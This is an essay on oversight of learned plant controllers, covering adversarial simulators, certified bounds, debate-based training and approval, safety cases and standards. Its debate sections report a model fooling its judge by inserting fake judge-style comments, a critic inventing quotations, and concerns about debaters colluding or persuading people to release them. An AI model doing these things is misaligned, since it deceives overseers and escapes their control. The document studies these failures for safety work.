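In five simulated control tasks, the adversarial simulator reduced the error in sensitive regions, such as ground contact and joint limits, by factors of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with a conventional simulator. In one task, the average error rose while the error in the sensitive regions fell by more than half. The conventional simulator in this comparison trained only on an initial dataset that under-represented those regions, so the adversarial simulator's additional data probably explain part of the gain.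 In the policy tests, where both methods had a million steps in the "real" environment, policies trained in the adversarial simulator performed close to the optimum in all four tasks.

The guarantee holds only if the data cover the states a policy will visit. Getting that coverage in a plant could be dangerous, because the opponent deliberately drives the plant into states where the twin is least reliable. It could also be slow, since a million steps at one action per second would take almost 12 days. A run-time gate could keep the opponent within safe limits, but the twin would then remain untested beyond them. A more capable controller might also find errors that the opponent missed.

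### Bounds on model error

Another remedy is to ask for proof that a plan is safe despite the twin's errors, and to refuse certification when there is none. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, study this for a fixed sequence of actions and a small number of observations of the real system. They show that once the plan enters a region without observations, a certifier can have at most two of these properties:

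- Its predicted range contains the true trajectory for every plant that fits the data.
- The predicted range is finite.
- It makes no assumption about the model error away from the data.

Two physical systems can agree at every observed point and differ by any amount between those points, so engineers have to supply a limit on how fast the simulator's error can change from one state or action to another. The ForeReach method of Huang and colleagues combines this limit with the observations, calculates every state the plan could lead to, and issues a certificate only if all of them are safe.

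Suppose the reactor's twin is known to be exact at the target, and the model error can change by at most 0.1 per unit of deviation. At x = 2 the error is then at most 0.2, and a certifier requires u = 0.8, the same amount needed for a growth factor of 1.15. If the limit is 0.3 per unit, the error could be 0.6. Even full cooling might then not be enough, so the certifier cannot certify any action.

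If engineers supply a limit that is too low, the certificate may be false. With a limit of 0.05 per unit, the certifier accepts u = 0.6, but the real reactor can then reach 2.1. The observation at the target does not reveal the mistake, but a second observation at x = 1 would, because the error there is already 0.1. Even if every observation is consistent with the supplied limit, the limit could still be wrong where nobody has measured.

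Huang and colleagues observed such a failure in their experiments on two simulated systems. In one test, the data did not contradict the supplied limit even though the true limit was almost 32 times as large, and ForeReach certified a plan that hit an obstacle. With correct limits on a simplified car model, it certified 98 per cent of the safe plans that stayed close to a set of 400 observations, but none of the plans that went far from them.

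A common alternative, which calibrates a single error bound on all the data, became worse with more data. For plans far from the observations, its predicted range contained the true trajectory 42 per cent of the time with 25 observations but 4.5 per cent with 400. The extra observations all came from the familiar region, so they narrowed the range without adding information about the unfamiliar region. A digital twin that engineers recalibrate every day on normal operation could give false confidence in the same way.

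If the supplied limit is right, this guarantee holds no matter what produced the plan, even a controller that had searched for the twin's errors. But it covers only a fixed sequence of actions, not a policy that reacts to new measurements.

### Evidence from the controller already in place

A plant's owner can also train new controllers on the twin but judge them with plant data. Tangri and Calliess do this with records from a controller already running safely. Their method, Dejavu, gives more weight to records in which the current controller acted as the new one would have.

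Suppose that in a certain state the current controller chooses u = 0.6 half the time and u = 0.8 half the time, while the candidate would choose 0.6 80 per cent of the time. A record with 0.6 gets a weight of 1.6, and a record with 0.8 gets a weight of 0.4. The weighted average estimates the candidate's cost on the real plant before the candidate acts there. Dejavu installs the candidate only if an upper confidence bound on this cost is below the limit.

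Tangri and Calliess also limit the risk over the whole series of replacements. In their experiments, they capped the probability of ever installing a controller that exceeds the cost limit at 10 per cent, including 2.5 per cent for the chance that the first controller was already unsafe. A bad simulator cannot weaken this guarantee, because it only produces candidates that need more data to pass or never pass. In three simulated environments with deliberately optimistic simulators, Dejavu stayed within its guarantee and achieved higher reward than the other methods that stayed safe.

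The method needs a lot of data because the weights multiply over time. After ten steps like the one above, a record with 0.6 at every step has a weight of 110, but only about one record in 1,000 has 0.6 at every step. Two of the three experiments allowed ten million steps of plant data, which is almost four months at one action per second.

The current controller must also sometimes take the actions the candidate would take. A rule such as u = x always gives the same action in the same state, so its records contain no evidence about any other action. Engineers would first have to add small random variations to its actions. The guarantee also assumes independent runs and a plant that does not change, but pipes clog and catalysts age. It covers only the expected cost, so a candidate with a low average cost could still cause a rare, severe accident. The candidate must not have been trained or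 selected on the records used to judge it, because it could then be fitted to them.

### Debating where the twin is wrong

Engineers could use a debate to decide which part of the digital twin to test next. Halving a disputed trajectory shows only whether the debaters ran the model correctly, so settling a dispute about the model itself requires evidence from the physical plant.

Suppose the reactor has run under u = x for a year, and its records show next deviations of 0.65x + w, while the twin predicts 0.55x + w. Alice argues that the cooling is weaker than in the twin, 0.4 instead of 0.5. Bob argues that the growth factor is higher, 1.15 instead of 1.05. Both explanations fit every record, so the records alone cannot show which is right. At x = 2, Alice's explanation requires u = 0.5 and Bob's requires u = 0.8.

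The judge then asks for a test on which their predictions differ. If the operator holds the valve at its normal setting for one second at x = 1, Alice predicts 1.05 ± 0.1 and Bob predicts 1.15 ± 0.1. These ranges overlap, so a single result may fit both. If the disturbances are independent and equally likely to take any value in their range, a judge who averages 16 such tests and picks the closer prediction will be wrong less than once in 1,000 times.

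A bolder test could settle the dispute in one step. Alice predicts that reducing cooling as far as the valve allows for one second at x = 1 will give a result between 1.35 and 1.55, while Bob predicts 1.55 to 1.75. If either is right, the test settles the dispute and the reactor stays in the safe set. If both are wrong, the reactor could end up closer to the limit than either predicted. The judge therefore has to weigh the test's speed against its risk, preferably with a margin for explanations that nobody has proposed.

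The debaters should commit to their predictions before the test, or the loser could explain the result away. A result outside both predicted ranges counts against both debaters. If Bob earns more for exposing a large error in the twin than for winning an argument, he has the same incentive as the opponent that Dann and colleagues train. Unlike that opponent, he can use knowledge from outside the data, such as when somebody last cleaned the pipes.

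Nobody appears to have tried such a debate on a plant. The closest published procedure is by Zheng and colleagues, who use a measure of uncertainty to choose the next experiment. That measure covers only the parameters already in the equations. A debater could propose a mechanism missing from the equations, although two copies of the same AI system could both miss it.

A test result also applies only to the conditions of the test. Measurements at x = 1 do not prove that the growth factor is the same at x = 2, so the judge still needs a limit on how fast the model error can change. Some disputes have no acceptable test. If the debaters disagree about what happens when a condenser loses its cooling water, nobody will cut off the water to find out. The judge then has to rely on records of past incidents and tests of individual components, or reject any plan whose safety depends on the answer.

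## Using debate in training instead of during operation

A debate about the digital twin can take days because no control action has to wait for the verdict. Debates about the controller's own actions can be just as slow if engineers hold them during training. In this approach, called amortized oversight, the judge evaluates the controller's actions at that stage, and the trained controller then acts without anyone judging each action. Irving and colleagues intended debate to be used this way.

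A controller that acts 10,000 times a second makes 36 million decisions an hour. If one critique and one verdict take six seconds, a single AI judge would need almost seven years to review them all, so it can review only a sample. The same judge could finish 100,000 training debates in a week, and 170 copies could finish them in an hour. Extra copies wouldn't speed up a run-time gate, because each action would still be held for six seconds until its verdict was ready.

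| | Run-time gate | Amortized oversight |
|---|---|---|
| When the judge works | In every control cycle | During training |
| What it costs | A fast check for as long as the plant runs | Many slow judgements, repeated only when engineers retrain the controller |
| What it can guarantee | That each admitted action is safe, if the gate's model is right | At best, good behaviour on average in conditions like those in training |

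Amortized oversight relies on the policy generalizing from the debated actions to all the others. If debates train it not to cool at 0.2 when x = 1, its action at x = 1.01 will probably change too. Its action may not change in a state unlike any that came up in a debate.

### Debating treatments for sepsis

The closest published experiment, on drug doses, is described in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024). It used hospital records of 18,585 patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Every four hours, a policy chooses one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure, giving 25 possible treatments. It bases the choice on 44 features of the patient, such as heart rate, blood acidity and age.

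Sukovic and Radanovic first trained a baseline policy on medical outcomes alone. They then trained a second policy that also earned rewards for winning debates against the baseline:

1. Each policy chooses a treatment for the same patient.
2. Two debating agents, one for each treatment, take turns citing a feature of the patient, three each.
3. The judge, a small neural network, sees the treatments and the six cited values but nothing else about the patient. It scores how well the evidence supports each treatment.
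4. The second policy earns a debate reward of 5 if its treatment scores higher, −5 if it scores lower and 0 if the scores are equal.

The total reward at each step is

(1 − λ) × environment reward + λ × debate reward

The environment reward is 15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies, with smaller amounts along the way for changes in organ function and blood chemistry. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the debate.

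The judge learned from pairs of treatments in which the doctor's actual choice always counted as the better one. It identified the doctor's choice 65 per cent of the time when shown six features picked at random. When a trained agent picked all six to support that choice, the judge's accuracy rose to nearly 90 per cent, but no agent argued for the other treatment in this test.

A harder test added an adversary trained to mislead the judge. Agents that had learned by debating kept the judge's accuracy at about 85 per cent. With an agent that had learned to pick persuasive evidence without an opponent, accuracy fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This result is the best reason to train with an opponent, because evidence that looks convincing on its own may not convince the judge once an opponent has replied.

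The debates also changed the treatments. The two policies chose the same treatment 49 per cent of the time at λ = 0.25 and 35 per cent of the time at λ = 1. Where they differed, the judge increasingly preferred the second policy as λ rose. Sukovic and Radanovic report that medical performance hardly fell, although they also found a trade-off between the two goals. They estimated performance by reweighting old hospital records, much as Dejavu does with plant data, so neither policy treated a real patient.

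This is an early result, and a plant differs from the experiment in several ways. A valve can take any position, while the sepsis policy chose from 25 treatments. Comparing treatments was harder for the judge when they differed by at most one level in each drug, and most alternatives to a valve setting are at least that close. The policies also learned from fixed records, so their choices could not affect the patient's next state.

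A more serious problem is that the judge learned to prefer what doctors did, and no person judged any of the debates. The experiment therefore shows that a few well-chosen measurements can convey a known preference. A judge trained in the same way on the reactor operators' choices would penalize the learned controller whenever it improved on those choices, which would defeat the purpose of installing the controller.

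### Debate and continuous control

No published experiment appears to have used debate to judge continuous control actions. The closest is *Debate2Create* (2025), in which AI agents discuss the design of simulated robots. One agent proposes changes to a robot's body, and another criticises them and writes the reward function for training the robot's controller. A simulator then trains and tests each combination of body and reward, and the one with the highest score wins. Language-model judges comment on speed, stability and energy use, but do not choose the winner.

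The method improved on the original designs of all five robots, by factors of about 1.3 to 9. It also scored 18 to 35 per cent higher than a single pass that generated the same number of designs. The single pass used no test results, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the criticism. In at least one case, the agents noticed a controller exploiting its reward by rocking back and forth and added a penalty for moving backwards.

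The controllers in *Debate2Create* send continuous commands to the robot's joints, but the agents never debate those commands. The agents also work towards a shared goal, whereas the debaters in the original debate proposal compete.

### Debate training at Google DeepMind

The strongest evidence on training with debate comes from Google DeepMind, where Kenton and colleagues trained a language model, Alice, to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, judged Alice's solutions. In the debate version, the same model that played Alice also played a critic, Bob, which argued that the solution was wrong before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was its share of the votes, and Bob's was the rest.

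Neither Alice nor the judge had access to the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues used the answers only to measure accuracy and to train a third version for comparison.

| What Alice was trained on | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict on her solution | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. The difference after the peak matters more than these two percentage points. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she learned to fool the judge. Her most common method was to insert comments that looked like the judge's or Bob's, which she did in about 90 per cent of solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak.

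This stability would be valuable in a plant, where engineers have no answer key for deciding when to stop training. But they would need more training steps, because Kenton and colleagues used half of each batch to train Bob and had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the game stable.

After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only Alice's first answer and discard Bob. They accept that Bob may lie, as long as his attacks force Alice to give correct and convincing solutions. Some of his attacks were sound and pointed to steps she had skipped. He also quibbled over the wording of problems, wrote in capitals, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for their "catastrophic" flaws. He invented quotations when the judge was deliberately weakened. Adding a rebuttal from Alice helped with the weakened judge but made no difference with the normal one.

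Alice's accuracy collapsed in the early runs, where Bob won by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but may also keep Bob from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it.

In another test, they told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at a similar level to before. They call this a mild test, since an instruction is easier to unlearn than a bad objective learned in earlier training.

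All of these tasks were in mathematics, where problems have definite answers and steps can be checked on paper. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive nonsense may be harder to detect in less clear-cut subjects. Whether a reactor ran well for an hour depends partly on priorities and partly on what would have happened otherwise. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) also points out that a critic's objection only helps if the judge recognises that it is sound.

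### Good on average, unsafe in the worst case

The main objection to amortized oversight is that training improves average behaviour, while a plant has to stay safe even in its worst hour. The example reactor overheats after four seconds of minimum cooling, so a controller that performs well on average could still let it overheat.

Suppose a policy wrongly chooses minimum cooling in 0.1 per cent of seconds, or about 86 times a day. If the mistakes are independent, four in a row occur about once in 30,000 years. If they always come in runs of four, the reactor leaves its safe set more than 20 times a day. Debates about single actions sampled at random would give the policy the same score in both cases.

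Clustering is the more realistic assumption. The state changes little from one second to the next, so a policy that chooses a bad action now will probably choose a similar one a second later.

Random samples also contain few emergencies. A fault that lasts ten minutes and occurs once a year would appear in about two of 100,000 debates about randomly chosen seconds of operation. Engineers can add debates about simulated faults, but they can only simulate faults they have thought of.

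### The low-stakes condition

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out when good average behaviour is enough. Developers write a safety case to argue, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It has to establish four claims:

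1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. This fraction stays small after deployment, because debates and retraining continue.
4. The agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

The fourth claim requires a low-stakes setting, in which a few decisions can do only a little damage. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause and k the number of decisions made before the next retraining. The setting is low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake.

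Buhl and colleagues try to meet this condition by isolating the agent. It works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and produces a research paper, and further debates check the paper before it is used. The developers then reset the data centre so that errors from different sessions cannot add up. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as it could, then argue that sabotage would take more bad actions than the error rate allows.

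An unprotected plant does not meet the condition. If engineers retrain the reactor's policy every night, it makes 86,400 decisions between corrections, and four of them can cause an accident. Nobody can reset the reactor after an explosion. The third claim also becomes harder to support, because Buhl and colleagues want the debates after deployment to cover every action, which is impossible at 10,000 actions a second. Debating 600 of an hour's 36 million actions gives only about a 0.2 per cent chance of sampling any of 100 consecutive bad actions.

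Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the third and fourth claims fail when stakes are high. One of their ideas for such settings is to debate several candidate actions before choosing one. This might work for a setpoint or a dispatch plan, but it is too slow for a fast control loop.

Readers of the online version, which UK AISI published, raised further objections. One doubted the setup would contain the debaters and the judge, because they might together persuade a person to let them out. The authors agreed that the low-stakes claim is the weakest part of their argument. They called it a stopgap that let them focus on the rest of the argument, and thought other controls could manage the problem for a time.

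Others worried that the debaters would cooperate against the judge. The authors replied that a debater who conceals an opponent's mistake gives up the reward for exposing it. Evidence that neither debater is missing such rewards would therefore count against collusion. The authors do not yet know how to get this evidence, and another critic argued that getting it in the worst case may be almost as hard as the whole problem of making AI systems trustworthy.

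In a third exchange, which is especially relevant to plants, a reader asked what would happen if a debate relied on Newtonian physics for questions that the theory gets wrong. The authors answered that debaters could still point out that a question lies outside the range in which the theory has been tested, even if nobody knows a better theory. Bob could similarly object that engineers have never compared the twin with the real reactor above x = 1.5. The judge would then not have to rely on the twin's prediction there, but this might prevent the policy from using a good action.

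A run-time gate can bring the plant closer to the low-stakes condition by keeping the reactor in its safe set. Debate training then has to deal only with losses such as wasted water or a spoiled day's production, provided the owner can afford them.

### A training scheme for the reactor

Engineers could debate segments of a trajectory instead of single actions. The following scheme combines parts of published methods, but nobody appears to have tried it as a whole:

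1. The policy runs in the digital twin, and a program cuts the log into one-minute segments.
2. The program selects segments for debate. It favours simulated faults, states near a limit, and moments when the policy departs furthest from the old controller.
3. In the twin, a rival policy starts each selected segment from the same state and meets the same disturbances.
4. Alice argues for the policy's segment and Bob for the rival's. Both may cite measurements, past records and simulation results, within a word limit.
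5. A program checks the cited numbers, and the judge picks a winner.
6. A reward model, a neural network that predicts the verdicts, learns to score segments that nobody has debated.
7. The policy trains on a mixture of the plant's ordinary reward and the reward model's score, weighted by λ as in the sepsis experiment. The process then starts again with new segments.
8. The engineers install the finished policy behind a run-time gate, without the debaters, the judge or the reward model.

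Debating one-minute segments makes far better use of the judge's time. At six seconds per verdict, an hour of judging covers ten hours of the reactor's operation. But a controller that acts 10,000 times a second takes 600,000 actions in each segment, so the judge is likely to miss a brief fault unless Bob points it out.

The sixth step is already common in robotics. In *MAPL* (2026), which trains walking robots, people or AI models compare pairs of trajectories, and a reward model learns from their choices. If it gives two segments the scores a and b, the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first is

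1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A lead of 1 corresponds to 73 per cent and a lead of 3 to 95 per cent. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lets people name their own criteria and compare trajectories on each one. A judge of the reactor could likewise give separate verdicts on water use and valve wear. Neither method uses a debate to make the comparison.

Nobody has tested whether a debate would improve these comparisons. Engineers could test this fairly easily by hiding known faults in simulated segments and measuring how often the judge finds them with and without the debaters. Kenton and colleagues' results give some reason for caution. When their judge saw two solutions side by side, without a critic, Alice learned to fool it even faster than when it saw only one solution.

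The weight λ must also be chosen carefully, because a verdict doesn't show how much better the winner is. At x = 1, the actions 0.7 and 0.8 have costs of 0.735 and 0.7425. Suppose the ordinary reward is minus the cost, and a debate gives the winner 1 and the loser −1. A wrong verdict then makes 0.8 look better than 0.7 whenever λ is above 0.4 per cent. For the clearly worse action 0.2, the threshold is only about 9 per cent. The judge could declare a draw when two actions are nearly equal, but in preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

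A verdict on a whole minute also doesn't show which of the 60 actions led to it. The reward model has to infer this from many segments, and it could credit a harmless action only because that action tends to precede a good one. Bob could help by naming the second when the policy went wrong, but the training method would need a way to use that information.

In the mathematics experiment, Alice both wrote the solutions and learned from the verdicts. The reactor's policy, however, is a small network that cannot argue, so a separate language model has to argue for it. A bad segment could win because that model argues better than Bob, and the policy would then learn to repeat it. Swapping the two debaters' sides and debating the segment again would expose some of these cases, but it would double the number of debates.

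Finally, both segments in a debate come from the same digital twin. If the twin overestimates the effect of cooling, a policy that cools too little can win even when the debaters are honest and cite every number correctly, unless Bob challenges the twin itself.

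## Approving the controller before it is installed

A policy that won its training debates in the digital twin may still fail in the real reactor, so before engineers connect it to the valve, the plant's owner can hold a separate debate about whether to install it. The judge assesses the policy as a whole: its objective, its training data, its test results, the conditions in which it may run and how its developers claim it will behave.

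### Why debate suits this decision better

At one action per second, the reactor's policy takes about 31.5 million actions a year. One verdict covers all of them, so the judge can take a month to reach it, but a wrong verdict could do correspondingly more harm.

Most questions about whether to approve a controller are in words, such as "Does the objective count valve wear?" or "When did anyone last test the emergency cooling?" A debater can quote a document and the judge can check the quote, much as in debates about text. Some answers depend on numbers that only a test or a program can supply. A long written case can also contain obfuscated arguments.

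The strongest reason to review a controller before it is installed is that the judge has time. A judge who does not know whether to approve it can say so, leave the old controller in charge, order a test and resume a week later. The delay loses only what the new policy would have saved. Even so, no practical delay is long enough to observe faults that occur once in ten years.

Debate about whole policies is therefore plausible, but no published experiment appears to have tried it on a plant controller.

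### The objective and the training data

Suppose the developers trained the reactor's policy to minimise a cost of x² + 0.5u² per second, plus a penalty of 100 each time the reactor leaves its safe set. A critic can show with one multiplication that the penalty is too weak, even though it is large next to ordinary costs of less than 1. A policy that lowers the ordinary cost by 0.01 per second saves about 315,000 a year, which outweighs the penalties for more than 3,000 departures from the safe set. The judge can follow this argument without understanding the network, and the developers would have to replace the penalty with a strict limit.

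The critic can also ask which operating conditions the training data covers. If x exceeded 1.5 in only 200 of ten million training seconds, good average results are weak evidence of how the policy handles a hot reactor.

### Distilling the policy into readable rules

Engineers can make a policy easier to read by training a decision tree or a short formula to imitate it. A well-known method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama described in 2018 in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*:

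1. The network runs in a simulator, and a program records its actions.
2. The program fits a decision tree to the records, giving more weight to states in which a wrong action would be costly.
3. The tree then runs in the simulator and makes mistakes, which lead to states the network avoided.
4. The program records what the network would have done in those states, fits a new tree and repeats the process.

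A tree with fewer than 1,000 nodes was enough to play the video game Pong perfectly. For the reactor, the result might be three rules, with mirror-image rules for a reactor that is too cold:

- If x is above 1.2, cool fully.
- Otherwise, if the upstream sensor predicts a colder feed, set u = 0.2x.
- Otherwise, set u = 0.7x.

The second rule would explain the action that surprised the operators, u = 0.2 at x = 1. It also gives a critic something specific to challenge, such as the reliability of the upstream sensor.

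A close imitation can still mislead the judge. If the tree and the network agree in 99 per cent of seconds, they disagree for 864 seconds a day, and four seconds of minimum cooling can cause an accident. The owner can avoid this problem by installing the tree instead of the network, although the tree performs somewhat worse. The owner could also prove a limit on how much the two differ. In the original reactor, the tree's action exceeds the minimum safe action by at least 0.6 in every state within the safe set. A proof that the network's action never differs from the tree's by more than 0.6 would therefore show that the network is safe too.

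### Verifying the whole network

Engineers can also prove properties of a neural network directly. The classic example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its original lookup table needed about two gigabytes of memory, so researchers compressed it into 45 small neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks, including that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching.

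Each network had 300 hidden units, and each unit is either on or off for a given input. Checking every combination would mean up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, so Reluplex split a unit into its two cases only when it had to. Some proofs still took more than a day. Tools based on bound propagation now solve most of the ACAS Xu problems in seconds or minutes. They can also handle some image networks with millions of weights, but usually only to prove that small changes to an image do not alter its classification.

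The ACAS Xu properties concern one piece of advice at a time, so proving them does not show that the aircraft will avoid a collision. A plant's owner needs a certificate that connects the network's individual actions to what happens afterwards. In their agenda for assuring learning-enabled systems, Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that a proof about a model has practical value only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system.

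A verifier can also check useful properties other than safety. For the reactor, engineers could use one to prove that the controller never gives a hotter reactor less cooling when all other measurements are the same. In a large plant, the verifier may return a physically impossible counterexample, such as a pressure and temperature that cannot occur together. The engineers then have to define which combinations are possible, and a critic can look for possible ones that they left out.

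### Commissioning in stages

Engineers can't tell from readable rules and proofs how the policy will behave in the real plant, but they can find out gradually by giving it more authority at each stage. In an advisory stage, operators see the policy's suggestions and decide whether to follow them. An advisory stage works only for setpoints and other slow decisions. In shadow running, the policy receives live measurements, and a program records its actions without applying them.

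Shadow running is safe, but it tests the policy only in states the reactor reaches under the old loop. While that loop, u = x, controls the reactor, disturbances cannot hold the deviation above about 0.22, so a year of shadow running may produce no evidence about how the policy would act at x = 1.5.

Limiting the policy's authority fills part of this gap. Suppose the policy may change the old loop's action by at most a. If it changes the action by d, the next deviation is 0.55x − 0.5d + w, so a reactor that starts near its target can never deviate by more than (0.1 + 0.5a)/0.45.

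| Authority | Largest deviation that any policy could cause |
|---|---|
| Shadow running (a = 0) | 0.22 |
| a = 0.1 | 0.33 |
| a = 0.5 | 0.78 |
| a = 1 | 1.33 |
| Full authority, no gate | Outside the safe set |

The limits hold even for the worst possible policy, as long as the reactor's equation is right. Each stage also produces measurements in states that the previous stage could not reach, and the judge can require those measurements before the next increase.

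Official guidance recommends a similar order. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, is a voluntary guide for operators of the computers that run physical equipment. It advises them to test first on dedicated test systems, then on realistic ones that include real hardware, and only then in production. It also advises them to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice.

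### A debated safety case for the reactor

The developers can present all this evidence in a safety case, which the judge examines using debate. This differs from the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, where much of the evidence comes from using debate during training.

Alice argues for installing the policy. Her top claim is that it will keep the reactor in its safe set for the next year. For a reactor that is too hot, the claim rests on four sub-claims:

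1. At normal cooling, the deviation grows by at most 5 per cent a second, plus a disturbance of at most 0.1.
2. Full cooling lowers the deviation by at least 0.4 per second.
3. Whenever x is between 1.3 and 2, the policy's action is at least 0.3x.
4. The thermometer's error is negligible.

The top claim follows by arithmetic. The worst case is x = 2, where the policy's action is at least 0.6 and the next deviation is at most 2.1 − 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.96. If the current deviation is below 1.3, the next deviation in a reactor with clean pipes is at most 1.97, even with minimum cooling. A verifier can prove the third sub-claim, but the others need measurements.

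Bob, the critic, attacks the second sub-claim. He points out that the engineers took all their measurements between November and April, when the river that supplies the cooling water is cold. He predicts that in August, full cooling will lower the deviation by only 0.30. The worst case would then be 2.02, outside the safe set. The run-time gate would not prevent this, because it uses the same outdated figure for the cooling.

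The judge can have summer test results before August if engineers heat the cooling water to its summer temperature and run pairs of one-second tests. Both tests in a pair start from the same temperature, but one uses normal cooling and the other uses full cooling. The difference between the two results measures the effect of cooling, even if the 5 per cent growth figure is wrong. If the disturbances are independent and equally likely to take any value in their range, the chance that the average difference over 32 pairs is off by more than 0.05 is less than 1 in 1,000.

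Suppose the tests give 0.46, so Bob was wrong about the warm water. He then finds maintenance records showing that deposits in the pipes reduce the figure by about 0.02 a month. At that rate it will fall below one third, the minimum for safety, in the seventh month. Alice's claim about the whole year is therefore false unless somebody cleans the pipes.

The judge can still approve the policy on the condition that engineers repeat the test every month and that the old loop takes over if the result is below 0.41. This threshold is the minimum of 0.333 plus 0.05 for measurement error and 0.02 for the decline before the next test, rounded up. If the decline continues, the old loop will take over after the third monthly test. That loop is safe even if the figure falls to 0.2, so the engineers will have time to arrange a cleaning.

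### Safety standards

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels. The current second edition, from 2010, mentions AI mainly to advise against using it for fault correction at the three higher levels. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. Voting on the draft of its first part closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI and adds independence requirements for the people who carry out safety assurance. A debate would need a similar requirement for its critic.

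The new edition divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are adequate for class I, class II needs additional measures, and class III has no recognised set of measures yet. According to the draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the standard will apply to class I software, and to class II together with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The final wording may differ.

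TS 22440 is also unfinished. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of its third part, which contains examples, in April 2026. As DIN's *Artificial intelligence* summarises the first part, it sets requirements for three uses:

- AI inside a safety function
- a conventional safety function that protects against an AI system's errors
- AI that helps to design or check safety functions

A learned controller behind a conventional gate belongs to the second group. For now, engineers can consult ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which covers the same uses but only gives guidance.

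IEC 61511 applies these principles to chemical works, refineries and similar plants. The collection of the standard published in February still contains the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026). The standard mainly concerns the protection layer, which shuts equipment down when ordinary control fails. Unless engineers also build the ordinary control system to the standard, they may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A convincing debate would not change this limit. If the control system fails dangerously once every 11 years and the protection layer fails at most once in 100 demands, an accident happens at most once in about 1,100 years on average. But once every 11 years is the lowest failure rate that engineers may assume for the control system, and a learned controller could fail much more often.

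For nuclear plants, IEC (2026) has published a third edition of IEC 61513, the standard for instrumentation and control important to safety. It covers upgrades of existing plants as well as new ones. *GURU*, a paper from a company that sells a system of this kind, summarises other nuclear and aviation guidance:

- A 2024 assessment by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. It lists unfamiliar conditions, rare inputs and the lack of an independent way to know the right output among the weaknesses of AI.
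- The regulator's proposed 2026 rule for microreactors anticipates autonomous operation.
- Aviation guidance places learned components behind an independently designed monitor, with a human supervising.

Some of these documents are only proposals, concept papers or unfinished standards. CISA also warns that current AI standards are mostly designed for office and business computing.

### The EU AI Act

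The EU AI Act treats some of these systems as high-risk because they are safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The Act requires their developers to enable people to understand each system's limits, notice faults, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

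The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of these duties for critical infrastructure. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products such as pressure equipment. *The National Law Review* reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

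Many learned controllers may fall outside these rules. The example reactor is not listed as critical infrastructure. A controller that only reduces a waterworks' energy use may not count as a safety component if an independent gate prevents its failures from endangering anyone. The Act also lets developers assess their own critical infrastructure systems without an outside body, so an owner who wants a critic has to find one.

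When a controller acts too fast for people to override each action, the practical way for them to oversee it during operation is by being able to stop it and hand control to a fallback.

### Rare states and ageing equipment

Engineers can learn little about rare faults from tests. If the policy runs for 30 days without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident only that failures happen less than once every ten days. They would need three years without a failure to be equally confident that failures happen less than once a year.

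A response that is usually cautious can also be wrong in a rare state. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi in San Francisco that misinterpreted a collision and pulled over instead of staying where it was, dragging a pedestrian across the street.

Network verification helps because it covers rare combinations of measurements as thoroughly as common ones. Engineers can also restrict the states in which the policy has control. If the old loop takes over whenever the reactor deviates by more than 1, the policy's worst possible action can raise the deviation to 1.65, and full cooling then lowers it to at most 1.34. The safety argument then doesn't depend on what the policy does, but it still depends on the equation.

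Evidence gathered at installation becomes outdated as equipment ages. The monthly cooling test addresses one known cause of this. For the others, CISA recommends monitoring for model drift and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to a controller without AI.

### Controllers that keep learning

Approval covers one set of network weights, but a controller that keeps learning changes its weights. CISA encourages operators to keep updating AI models with new plant data, after validating them in simulation. Safety standards are stricter about changes. The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* includes requirements for any organisation that modifies safety-related software. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* (2018) reports that changes to a plant's safety instrumented system must meet IEC 61511.

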